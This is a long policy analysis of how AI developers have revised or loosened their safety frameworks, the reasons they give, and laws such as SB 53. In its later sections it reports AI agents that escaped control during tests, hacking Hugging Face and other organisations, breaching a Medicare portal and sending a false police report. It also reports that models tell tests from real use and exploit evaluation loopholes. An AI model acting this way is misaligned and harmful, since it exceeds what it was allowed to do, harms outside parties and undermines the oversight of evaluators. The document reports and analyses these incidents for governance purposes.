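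Version 3.4 also clarifies that the rate of progress must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Suppose growth in computing power slows, so that human researchers alone would achieve only a threefold improvement per year, but AI tools bring this back up to ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, because two years at the slower rate would also give 3 × 3 = 9. But progress is no faster than it used to be, so the model hasn't crossed the threshold by this route. Anthropic excludes this case because such a trend might continue steadily instead of speeding up.

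This definition is a defensible way to look for runaway progress, but Anthropic uses the same threshold to decide whether a model is "highly capable", which determines when an external review is required and when the clauses on competitors can require the company to delay. Setting the threshold higher therefore makes those duties begin later. The new definition was in force for Anthropic's next Risk Report, which it published within about five weeks of this revision.

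Under version 3.0, "separate internal reviewers" had to comment on a draft Risk Report. Under version 3.4, Anthropic "will solicit comprehensive internal feedback". The company may still use people who didn't work on the draft, but it no longer promises to. This change is easy to miss because the changelog for version 3.1 lists a revision to "how we use internal feedback" without mentioning the reviewers' independence.

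### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind also loosened parts of its framework between versions 2.0 and 3.0, both from 2025. It dropped a "2x" benchmark for how much AI would have to speed up AI research. An outsider who estimated that a model had made research two and a half times as fast could have cited that benchmark. Without it, Google can more easily argue that the speedup isn't large enough.

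Google also removed the names of its review councils and allowed itself to compare its models' risks with those of competitors' models. The comparison could matter more, because it can change whether Google considers a risk acceptable.

xAI dropped the capability thresholds in its February 2025 draft from the final version it published in August. The two versions also differ on outside testing, so any argument about whether xAI broke a promise on testers has to quote the right one. Dropping a line from a draft is less serious than dropping a commitment in force, but xAI had published the draft to meet its promise at the Seoul summit, so outsiders had some reason to take it seriously.

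### What a competitor can change

Anthropic's pause commitment always had an exception. According to GovAI, the 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception in the second version was much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

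Version 3.0 reverses Anthropic's default for the most dangerous future models. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors were careless. It now begins with weaker safeguards and must strengthen them if it is clearly ahead or if its competitors are careful. With perfect information about competitors, the two rules would often lead to similar results. They differ most when Anthropic can't tell what competitors are doing, which it expects to happen in many cases. In those cases, the old rule kept the strong safeguards in place, while the new one doesn't require Anthropic to delay.

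When Anthropic isn't clearly in the lead, it has to delay only if it has strong evidence that *all* competitors that have highly capable models, or are about to, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. One careless competitor is therefore enough to release Anthropic from the duty. If there are five such competitors, and for each one there is an independent 80% chance that Anthropic has this evidence, the chance that it has the evidence for all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

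A third clause commits Anthropic to make a "significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar, though not necessarily to delay a model to do so. GovAI considers this a valuable addition because it rewards companies for raising standards.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). This clause resembles Anthropic's old one. OpenAI must announce any such change, which is useful because outsiders will know that it has used the exception.

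Comparisons with competitors can let small increases in risk add up to a large one, even if every company applies them honestly. If five developers in turn each release a model that adds 10% to the existing level of risk, and each considers 10% too small to matter, the total risk rises by about 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to acknowledge in its Risk Reports when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

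### OpenAI's unfinished revision

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework for the first time since 2023. The company, which called the framework "a living document", simplified its scale to two thresholds, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the new Safeguards Reports as a way to give more detail on whether protections work.

On 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework again. It wanted to combine its rules on monitoring, alignment and security across training and release, but set no date. Two weeks later, it still used the existing framework to designate Astra as Critical. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, explains how the company protects its models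 in research, internal use and public release. But OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the revision by early December, so the April 2025 text remains the best standard for judging its conduct.

When the new version appears, readers should compare it with both the April 2025 text and what OpenAI has said it has been doing since August, such as isolating any work that runs model-written code and aiming to issue alerts within 30 minutes. For example, a promise to issue alerts within two hours would be stronger than the old text, which has no such deadline, but weaker than the company's stated 30-minute target.

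The most important sentence to look for is the instruction to halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified strong enough safeguards. No OpenAI model had reached that level when the instruction was written in April 2025. One now has, so following the instruction could disrupt the company's work much more than it would have then.

### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a second framework to meet new legal duties. Having two documents makes changes harder to track, because a company can weaken one without changing the other.

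Anthropic's voluntary policy leaves out the legal definitions and uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense. The company handles any statutory thresholds in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which, according to Gallagher, leaves out most of the detailed promises. If she is right, Anthropic could remove the pause commitment from its policy in February without changing much in the legally enforceable document.

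OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a scale of dangerous abilities fairly similar to the Preparedness Framework's, and its highest tier for cyberattacks closely matches that framework's Critical threshold. OpenAI applies the governance document to models it has released and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. The document's rules on safeguards can stop a release, but they don't include the Preparedness Framework's instruction to halt development.

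OpenAI covers harmful manipulation only in the governance document. It sets no tiers for this risk, and it considers monitoring after release better than testing beforehand. The company has therefore added a risk to its list without saying what result would prevent a release.

Some sentences in the document describe past conduct instead of making a promise. For example, OpenAI writes that it "has treated" models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex. This practice is cautious, but OpenAI could stop it without breaking its word.

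### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics argue that a commitment is useful only if it still holds when it becomes hard to keep. If a developer can rewrite it just before that point, outsiders can't rely on it and have less reason to believe the developer's other promises. GovAI reports complaints that Anthropic had made the pause commitment appear more binding than it was.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, answered in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the change. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Anthropic also announced the change openly and gave its reasons, chiefly that one company's pause could leave less careful competitors in the lead.

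This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic breached its policy. The policy allowed revisions, and removing a commitment isn't the same as violating it while it is in force. But this doesn't fully answer the charge that Anthropic misled people. Karnofsky himself wrote that it had been "easy to get the impression" that the company was binding itself. GovAI says that Anthropic failed to correct that impression, which surely helped its reputation.

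The old exception also doesn't quite cover what Anthropic did. It applied when another developer was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. In February, Anthropic wrote that it was preparing for a world in which one developer pauses while others carry on, and that this situation "has not yet arisen". It didn't announce that the exception's condition had been met. The company used its general power to amend the policy, not the narrower exception that readers of the footnote would have expected.

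GovAI was at first rather negative about the rewrite but came to see it more favourably. It considered three options for Anthropic if the company can't build the required safeguards in time: pause and fall behind, use its exception and be tempted to argue that its models add little risk, or openly drop the commitment and add other measures. GovAI prefers the last because it thinks being honest about constraints is better than making a promise the company won't keep. It had already thought a pause unlikely.

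That argument justifies admitting that the promise was unrealistic, but it doesn't justify every part of the replacement. As GovAI points out, Anthropic could have made more commitments that don't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. OpenAI's next revision will be early evidence of whether they do.

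Anthropic rewrote a commitment that many people had reasonably understood as firmer than its text. A commitment can have value even if the company can revise it. Anthropic built the ASL-3 safeguards while the old policy was in force, and it has kept them. But outsiders should treat a promise about future models as a statement of the company's current intentions.

A notice period would make such promises more reliable. Anthropic must publish a new version "prior to or on its effective date", so it can change the framework without notice, and it announced version 3.0 on the day that version took effect. If developers had to announce any change that weakens a commitment 90 days before it took effect, employees, researchers and governments could object while the old rule still applied, and a developer couldn't drop a safeguard in the same week that a new model needed it.

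## The reasons developers give, and how to test them

xAI weakened its framework in August 2025 by changing "would" to "may" in several places, and published no reason. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a stated reason, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards. The problem seems to be common. According to NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), an outside review found that leading AI companies had "quietly" backed away from some safety protocols.

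Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its commitment to pause, so its reasons are the easiest to examine. Between them, developers cite competition, cost and delay, requirements that no company can meet alone, immature measurement methods and ambiguous wording. Legal exposure probably also matters, though companies rarely mention it.

### Rivals and the cost of waiting

When Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, cited competition. He told TIME that Anthropic saw little sense in binding itself alone while its rivals were "blazing ahead". The argument is that if a careful company pauses and its rivals don't, less careful companies will build the dangerous models anyway. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently gone further, suggesting that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

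Several companies have since slowed down on their own. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed a longer delay, of at least six weeks, to the next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from a huge body of data. The main purpose was to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

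Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up nearly half its lead. No incident had forced the company to act, according to the passage from the essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

These cases refute the claim that no company can slow down alone, but they weaken Kaplan's argument much less. He objected to promising a pause in advance, and Anthropic chose this pause freely. The delays also lasted weeks, whereas building the strongest safeguards might take years. And OpenAI was holding back models that autumn too, so Anthropic risked less by waiting than it would have if OpenAI had not slowed down.

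Kaplan's argument is weakened by the fact that every company can use it at once. Anthropic and OpenAI can each point to the other, and each is right about the other partly because both reason this way. One critic of the February rewrite added that caution isn't a fixed trait of a company, and that a developer loses it by keeping pace with its least careful rival.

Competition can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, but that doesn't show that recruits were the cause.

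Cost is a more convincing reason for some departures than for others. Security that can withstand state attackers could slow a whole company, but appointing a risk officer or publishing a risk tolerance costs very little. Even an expensive safeguard may cost less than a company fears. Anthropic wrote that it had built its ASL-3 safeguards at "reasonable costs", and its shares rose on the news of the November delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The rise suggests that investors won't necessarily punish a company for waiting, though the delay may still have cost Anthropic money.

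### When one company can't meet the requirement

Anthropic's old policy implied that its most capable future models would need protection from state-backed thieves. The company cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, on what this would take. RAND's highest security standard, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. RAND says that meeting this standard is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

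RAND's judgment is better evidence than a company's own complaint that a rule is too hard, because RAND had no model to release. Anthropic also says it could have defined the higher standards loosely enough to meet them easily, but chose not to because that would have undermined the policy's purpose. Outsiders would have found a loose definition much harder to notice than an open retreat.

But the impossibility of a safeguard doesn't by itself justify going ahead, because under the old policy Anthropic was supposed to wait if it couldn't protect a dangerous model. To justify continuing, Anthropic also needs Kaplan's argument that waiting would leave the field to other developers. Impossibility also explains only the changes to the hardest requirements. It doesn't explain, for example, why version 3.0 no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons.

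### Karnofsky's case against hard commitments

Holden Karnofsky gave a different reason for the rewrite. He argued that a severe penalty for reaching a threshold distorts the judgment of the people who decide whether a model has reached it. This reason would apply even if Anthropic had no competitors.

Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023. He hoped they would push companies to build safeguards quickly, give governments tested practices to turn into law, and create more agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal.

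Karnofsky says the policy worked well while its targets were achievable. To make its models resist jailbreaks about biological weapons, Anthropic needed help from many departments with other priorities. Staff had to build filters into the company's products, handle complaints about false alarms, decide which customers deserved exemptions and get partners to run the same filters. Everyone knew the goal mattered because the company had publicly committed to it. Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic would have reached the same level of protection without that commitment.

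He saw no plausible way to build the defences required at the next level in time without something close to a pause, possibly for years. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement didn't apply soon. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed the capability threshold, it would have to slow down or stop, which would hurt the company badly and, in his view, do little for the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track, but he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

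Karnofsky's remedy was to separate the assessment from the penalty. Anthropic now describes the risk in its Risk Reports, however high it is, and sets public goals for its safeguards in its Roadmap. He wants these goals to be ambitious but achievable, because a runner goes faster when trying for a personal record than for a world record. If a team misses a goal, the company is embarrassed, its leaders are annoyed and performance reviews reflect it. He admits that this is a weaker threat than a halt to training, and that it is not yet clear whether it will work.

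Karnofsky's description of the pressure is credible, partly because it is unflattering to his employer. A Scrum team that earned a bonus for finishing twenty points would face the same temptation to count an untested feature as done. Its company could abolish the bonus or have someone else count the points. Karnofsky mostly chose the equivalent of abolishing the bonus, which was to remove the consequence of crossing a threshold. Giving an outside body the power to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold could have removed much of the pressure while keeping the consequence.

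He was cautious about the second because outside review was still experimental and many organisations with the right expertise have social or financial ties to Anthropic's staff. Those are good reasons to start slowly, but weaker reasons to require outside review only when models can automate the work of large research teams.

There is a little evidence that the new system makes candour easier. Anthropic admitted in August that it had underestimated the risk from its unfiltered contractor platforms, and the new policy didn't require a pause. Nobody can know whether the company would have been less frank under the old policy.

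### People who relied on the promise

Some critics objected regardless of the new policy's merits, because they had relied on the old one. One wrote that he had asked Anthropic employees about an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward. He said they had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company like a sailor tied to a mast, and had offered it as the firm commitment he could hold them to. Another critic said that people had chosen careers because of the old policy.

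Karnofsky replied that he expected some truth in these complaints but was surprised at how few details he had seen of who promised what to whom. He added that his own writing had always discussed exceptions. That defends him better than it defends Anthropic, since listeners couldn't be expected to trust his essays over assurances from the company's staff. As the first critic argued, if the commitment depended on what rivals did, Anthropic could have written that into the policy.

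Chris Painter, the director of METR, found the change understandable but worrying. In Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, he welcomes the emphasis on reporting but warns of a "frog-boiling" effect. Without a fixed limit, a company can accept one small increase in danger after another and find a plausible reason each time.

### Unused practices and missing methods

Immature measurement is a good reason only where better methods don't yet exist. Stelling and colleagues distinguish between an adoption problem, in which companies don't use mature practices, and an innovation problem, in which nobody may have developed the practice yet. Banks and airlines have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so an AI company without them probably has an adoption problem. Setting a risk tolerance for a new kind of AI model, and showing that safeguards keep the risk below it, may require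 methods that no industry has.

The scores give a rough way to tell the two apart. If any company's text on a subject scores well, the others could have copied it.

| Part of the framework | Score for the best available text | More likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Roles and oversight | 75% | Adoption |
| Estimation: analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | Innovation |
| Quality assurance: security against theft | 74% | Adoption |
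| Quality assurance: safeguards against misuse | 40% | Innovation |

In quality assurance, security teams can borrow from decades of work on protecting computer systems, while filters and refusals for AI models are new. "We don't know how yet" is therefore a much better explanation for failing to prevent jailbreaks than for failing to control who has access to the weights.

Some governance scores don't fit this explanation neatly. Large companies with established governance practices should do well if they only need to copy them, but Microsoft scores 25% and Amazon 21%, compared with Anthropic's 49%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI may need different governance, that companies haven't applied their experience to their frameworks, or that they face different incentives. The second possibility fits Microsoft's internal audit score, the highest of the twelve, which it earned by mentioning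 that its ordinary corporate audits also cover the framework.

Companies can adopt a borrowed practice quickly once they decide to. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and cited as a precedent bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators had started work by the end of November.

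The lack of a search for unknown kinds of risk is only partly an innovation problem. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, included a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories of risk as they emerged, and researchers have published methods for such a search.

A company that really does lack the methods to measure a risk still has to decide what to do in the meantime. OpenAI chose caution when it was unsure about GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber abilities, as did Anthropic in its "zone of ambiguity" over biological weapons. If a company resolves the uncertainty caused by poor measurement in its own favour, that choice needs another explanation.

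### Ambiguous wording and the law

Ambiguous wording is a weaker excuse for AI developers than for Scrum teams, who may misread the Scrum Guide because somebody else wrote it. AI developers wrote their own frameworks and can correct unclear sentences.

The law gives companies a reason to write vague commitments. California can fine developers for violating their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains uncertain. Fortune reported that the same law bars companies from misleading statements about their compliance. A promise to catch 99% of attacks could therefore become evidence against a company that caught 96%, while a promise to take "appropriate" measures is much harder to break. Still, we can only infer that any particular company wrote vaguely for this reason. The fines are also small for companies of this size, so embarrassment may worry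 them more.

Companies openly cite a different legal difficulty. Amodei wrote in September that some ways for AI companies to agree on a slower pace are "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In June, OpenAI argued that the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Both positions give a company a reason to want legislation, but neither prevents it from keeping a promise about its own models.

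### Which Scrum reasons recur

AI developers may depart from their safety frameworks to save time, much as software teams depart from Scrum. A German company that didn't want a developer to spend hours on the Scrum Master's job made the same kind of trade as an AI company that doesn't want to spend weeks on a safeguard. Another reason found in both fields is that the rules don't fit the work. Anthropic wrote its first policy when its models were essentially chatbots, and could reasonably find that some rules no longer suited models that act on their own.

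Old hierarchy matters much less for AI developers. In the Scrum studies, project managers kept powers they had held before their companies adopted Scrum. Anthropic and OpenAI are younger than most of those companies' hierarchies and designed their own decision rules, so they can't easily blame an inherited structure, and none of the developers' main explanations relies on one.

Competition between firms is the one reason that is new compared with Scrum. Software companies compete too, but a team doesn't usually skip its Retrospective because a rival's team skipped one. Rivals' actions can change both how much an AI developer loses by keeping a safeguard and how much danger the safeguard prevents, so competition is a more serious reason for AI developers than it would be for Scrum teams. It is also harder to check, because rivals keep much of their safety work secret.

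### Three questions to ask about a reason

*Did the company state the reason before relying on it?* METR's 2023 introduction to these policies suggested an exception for a company whose rivals were rushing ahead, provided it openly admitted that its own work was no longer safe. If a developer publishes such an exception in advance, people can decide how much to rely on its promise. An exception first announced on the day of a release deserves more suspicion.

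*Does a substitute serve the same purpose?* When remote Scrum teams gave up the shared office, they kept short logs of decisions so that absent colleagues still knew what had happened. Anthropic uses its Risk Reports to tell the public about a danger that a pause was supposed to prevent, so the reports replace only part of what the pause commitment offered.

*Does the company give the reason only when a release is due?* If so, the deadline is probably the real reason for the departure. A company that believes its stated reason should also act on it when that is inconvenient.

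OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex is weak when judged by these questions. The company blamed ambiguous wording and said its rule on misalignment safeguards covered only models with long-range autonomy.

OpenAI clarified this point only when it released the model, ten months after publishing the framework, so the answer to the first question is no, at least in public.

The second answer is more favourable. The safeguards exist to stop a deceptive model from causing severe harm, and a model that can't act alone for long would have trouble causing such harm. Good evidence of this limit would have been a reasonable substitute for the safeguards, but OpenAI had no robust test of how long the model could act alone.

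On the third question, OpenAI gave its explanation alongside a release, and one release can't establish a pattern. Its later conduct adds some evidence. In August it introduced much stricter monitoring of internal use, which helps serve the rule's purpose. But it doesn't appear to have corrected the sentence by early December, perhaps because it is waiting until it finishes revising the whole framework.

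Overall, ambiguous wording explains why people disagreed about the rule, but it doesn't justify choosing the lenient reading without telling anyone first.

That verdict concerns the reason OpenAI gave, not its motive. A company can honestly believe a bad argument, or give a good one that had little to do with its decision. Engadget's headline described Anthropic's February rewrite as coming "in the wake of" a Pentagon pressure campaign, and critics pointed out that people defending the change had a financial interest in the company's success. Karnofsky, however, had begun pushing for the rewrite a year earlier. His account makes it unlikely that the Pentagon prompted the rewrite, but it can't show why everyone else at Anthropic agreed.

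A company's record is somewhat better evidence of its motives than its explanations are, but the record is usually mixed. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

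## Who bears the cost when a commitment is dropped

A Scrum team that stops holding Retrospectives mostly harms its own project. If nobody discusses why the testers keep getting work late, the next Sprint will have the same problem, and the team will have to work overtime or the clinics will get software with features missing. The clinics chose this team and can complain at the Sprint Review, withhold payment or hire someone else.

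Hugging Face had no such say over OpenAI's test in July 2026. Hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state filed the lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November, arguing in part that governments, businesses and the public shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

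Other outsiders had similar experiences. Four advocacy groups list some of them in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a separate suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data.

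These harms were small compared with the ones that safety frameworks exist to prevent, and they don't prove that anyone broke a framework. California alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but no court has ruled on this. A developer could cause damage of this size while following its framework exactly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, covers only far greater harm.

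### Finding out too late

The clinics' untested cancellation feature caused trouble for two weeks before the testers found the fault. The delay was much longer in Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June but the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

In the Hugging Face case, California alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs for weeks and realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI says its own staff also noticed unusual activity. In both accounts, Hugging Face, which was not part of the test, had to discover the attack for itself.

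A developer can't rely on experience to show that it made a mistake when the potential harms are the worst ones. Suppose a careful developer's model has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and a careless developer's model has a 1% chance. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 0.999⁵, or 99.5%, for the careful developer and 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, for the careless one, so a clean five-year record is almost no help in telling them apart. A clean record would have to last about 120 years before it was three times as likely for the careful developer as for the careless one.

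Aviation and other dangerous industries became safer partly by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI developers can rely on this, because some of the possible harms are global or irreversible. Developers can instead test models before release, but these tests are becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability.

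Smaller failures do provide some feedback. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Each was a chance to learn, and OpenAI introduced much stricter monitoring after July. But other developers and the public can learn from a near miss only if they hear about it. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state accuses OpenAI of withholding details of the incidents and answering subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages.

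### Others who rely on the promise

A dropped commitment can also affect people who never encounter the model. Some of Anthropic's critics said that people had chosen careers because of its old policy, and governments accepted the companies' promises in Seoul. Lawmakers then built on those promises. Gallagher says the California and New York laws give legal weight to voluntary frameworks but let the companies decide what the frameworks contain. If a company weakens the framework it uses to comply, the state can hold it to less.

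Competitors may respond by lowering their own standards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards for a dangerous model block 99% of attacks, and another developer releases an equally dangerous model whose safeguards block only 80%. OpenAI might then settle for 90% under the competitor clause in its framework. A third company with a similar clause could then cite both to justify lowering its own safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could weaken standards across the industry.

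### How a departure becomes an offence

No law requires the clinics' developers to follow the Scrum Guide. Much the same was true of AI developers and their safety frameworks until California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state fine them for violating it. New York, Illinois and the European Union have their own laws.

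| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it. Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it. Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
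| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year. | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| The EU's AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks. Developers can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. | The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 |

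California and New York apply these duties to developers with annual revenue of at least about $500 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026; The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of these developers.

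SB 53 also covers models that companies use only internally. Every three months, developers must send California's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the National Law Review. They must also give employees an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised totals of the incidents it hears about, according to McGuireWoods (2025), which will give outsiders a little of the feedback they now lack.

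The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and New York can impose the same fine for a first violation. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. Early in 2026, Anthropic was reportedly approaching $20 billion in annual revenue. At that rate, it would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes, and a 3% fine would be $600 million.

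The size of the fine matters because safeguards can delay a profitable model. If a model earns $1 billion a year, a two-week delay costs about $38 million in revenue. A company that cared only about money would rather pay a guaranteed $1 million fine than wait. But a 10% chance of a $600 million fine has an expected cost of $60 million, so the same company would wait. Real companies also care about their reputation, and a state can fine them for several violations at once.

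The law treats the four classes of departure differently. A breach is the clearest offence under SB 53. Most omissions are legal, because developers largely decide what to promise, as Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers* points out. A rewrite is legal too, although the company must publish its reasons within 30 days of a material change. A court could settle a disputed reading, but only the attorney general can bring a case under SB 53, so neither Hugging Face nor The Midas Project could use it to sue OpenAI.

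### What has come of the cases so far

The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 could have been the first test of SB 53. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. No fine, court case or official finding over the model appears to have become public by early December, so the allegation remains unresolved.

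California sued OpenAI in November, mainly over the Hugging Face attack and other losses of control during testing. The state cites its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and wants civil penalties and a court order to stop the dangerous testing. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). That may be a fair objection to the choice of defendant, but it doesn't address whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

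The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a promise. Public nuisance is an old legal ground for stopping activities, such as pollution, that harm the community. A company that promises less can reduce its exposure to a claim that it misled people, but not to a claim that its tests endangered the public.

The European Commission had not opened a formal case by 6 December. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had attacked other organisations during tests. The proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

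The Commission may struggle to apply the AI Act to these incidents, because the Act exempts research and both companies were testing models when the attacks happened. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers had already questioned the Act's reach in October. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the exemption applies, the EU could not impose its largest fines in cases like the one in which OpenAI's models harmed Hugging Face.

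The US government has relied on voluntary promises. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, it signed an accord with six companies in September 2026, and the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. In December the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timeline for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later.

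This deadline had not yet passed on 6 December, so it was too early to say whether the companies had met it. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish their work, so they could meet the deadline by signing a contract. The auditors may also have to wait until the end of January for the standards they are supposed to check. Hiring the auditors first makes sense if they use January to learn how the companies work, but an outsider should ask for the first audit report before giving the companies much credit for the hiring.

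### Does the law lead companies to promise less?

SB 53 makes it easier to punish a company for breaking a promise than for never making one, which gives companies a reason to promise little. The Midas Project's founder described the law's minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". Anthropic gave this objection some support by writing a separate, thinner framework to comply with SB 53 instead of using its voluntary policy.

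But the law doesn't seem to have caused Anthropic's largest retreat. Karnofsky began pushing to rewrite the voluntary policy around early 2025, months before California's governor signed SB 53. Anthropic also kept many detailed commitments in that policy, and OpenAI added harmful manipulation as a risk in the framework it wrote for legal purposes. So far, the law appears to have affected which document contains a promise more than how much the companies promise overall. That still matters, because a state can't fine Anthropic for breaking a promise in a document with no legal force.

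The strength of this incentive depends on what a law enforces. A developer can't avoid California's incident reports or Illinois's audits by writing a thinner framework, because state law requires them directly. The EU's Code of Practice also sets criteria for what a framework must contain. The objection therefore applies mostly to the part of SB 53 that enforces whatever a company chose to write. It is a reason to add minimum requirements rather than to drop enforcement.

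Gallagher suggests borrowing the system used in financial accounting. In the United States, an expert nonprofit overseen by a federal regulator writes the accounting standards, so no public company writes the rules its auditors apply. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed an equivalent for AI, in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them. These bodies might compete by being lenient, because the developers would be their customers, so the government would have to be willing to take away their licences.

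### The case for flexible rules

Dean Ball, a policy writer whose view Gallagher discusses, sees the openness of SB 53 as a strength. He argues that AI is changing too quickly for policymakers to know the best standards, and that the people who build the technology should take the lead. Anthropic's early policy is good evidence for his view. If lawmakers had copied its sixfold safety buffer into law in 2023, every large developer would have had to demonstrate something that Anthropic later found it couldn't measure. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can make ineffective rules permanent, while waiting for good evidence can leave people unprotected.

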